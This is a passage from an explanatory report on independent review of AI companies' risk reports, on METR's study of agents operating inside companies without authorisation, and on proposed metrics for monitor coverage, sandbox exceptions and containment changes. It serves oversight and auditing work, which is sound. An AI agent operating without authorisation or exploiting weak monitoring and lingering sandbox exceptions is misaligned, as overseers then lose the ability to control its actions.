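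Jurkovic and colleagues agreed in October that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

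This is a reason not to rely on published descriptions, even from a company that discloses a lot. It also means the case for low risk weakens as models improve, unless safeguards improve too. But the reviewers had read only Anthropic's report, so they could not test a sandbox or follow a containment change from pull request to running system. METR expects later reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

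Anthropic's policy already describes better terms for a full external review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a risk report both covers models that meet the company's threshold for automating AI research and is too heavily redacted for a reader to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request one. About once a year, another outside party will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That check could confirm that a report came out on time, but it is not meant to assess whether the safeguards worked.

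METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated. It examines the chance that agents could operate inside a company without authorisation, which is closely related to containment. Studying several companies also makes it easier to tell one laboratory's weakness from a problem they all share. But the assessment covered only 16 February to 16 March, before the summer's incidents.

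The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but now welcomes them because they reveal problems the company did not have to disclose. His approval depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst problems.

### Figures that would help outsiders

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that laboratories regularly report how their safeguards are working, not only which ones they have. Useful figures include the share of agent activity that monitors cover, the time between an alert and the intervention, and the number of agent-written pull requests compared with the time reviewers have. They also suggest checking samples of past reviews and reporting the number and age of exceptions to sandbox rules.

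The age of exceptions would be especially informative, because a laboratory's containment might look unchanged if only the total were reported. If a laboratory had 40 exceptions in both January and June, and 35 of the original 40 were still open, most of its supposedly temporary exceptions would have lasted at least five months. If all 40 in June were new, it would be closing old exceptions but still creating many.

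Publishing a full list of exceptions could help attackers by showing where a laboratory's defences are weakest. Carlucci and colleagues therefore suggest publishing totals and showing the details to an auditor in confidence. For containment changes, a laboratory could publish how many loosened containment each quarter and what share of those had an independent approver. The auditor could pick 30 of those changes, read what the approvers wrote and test whether the sandboxes still match what they approved.
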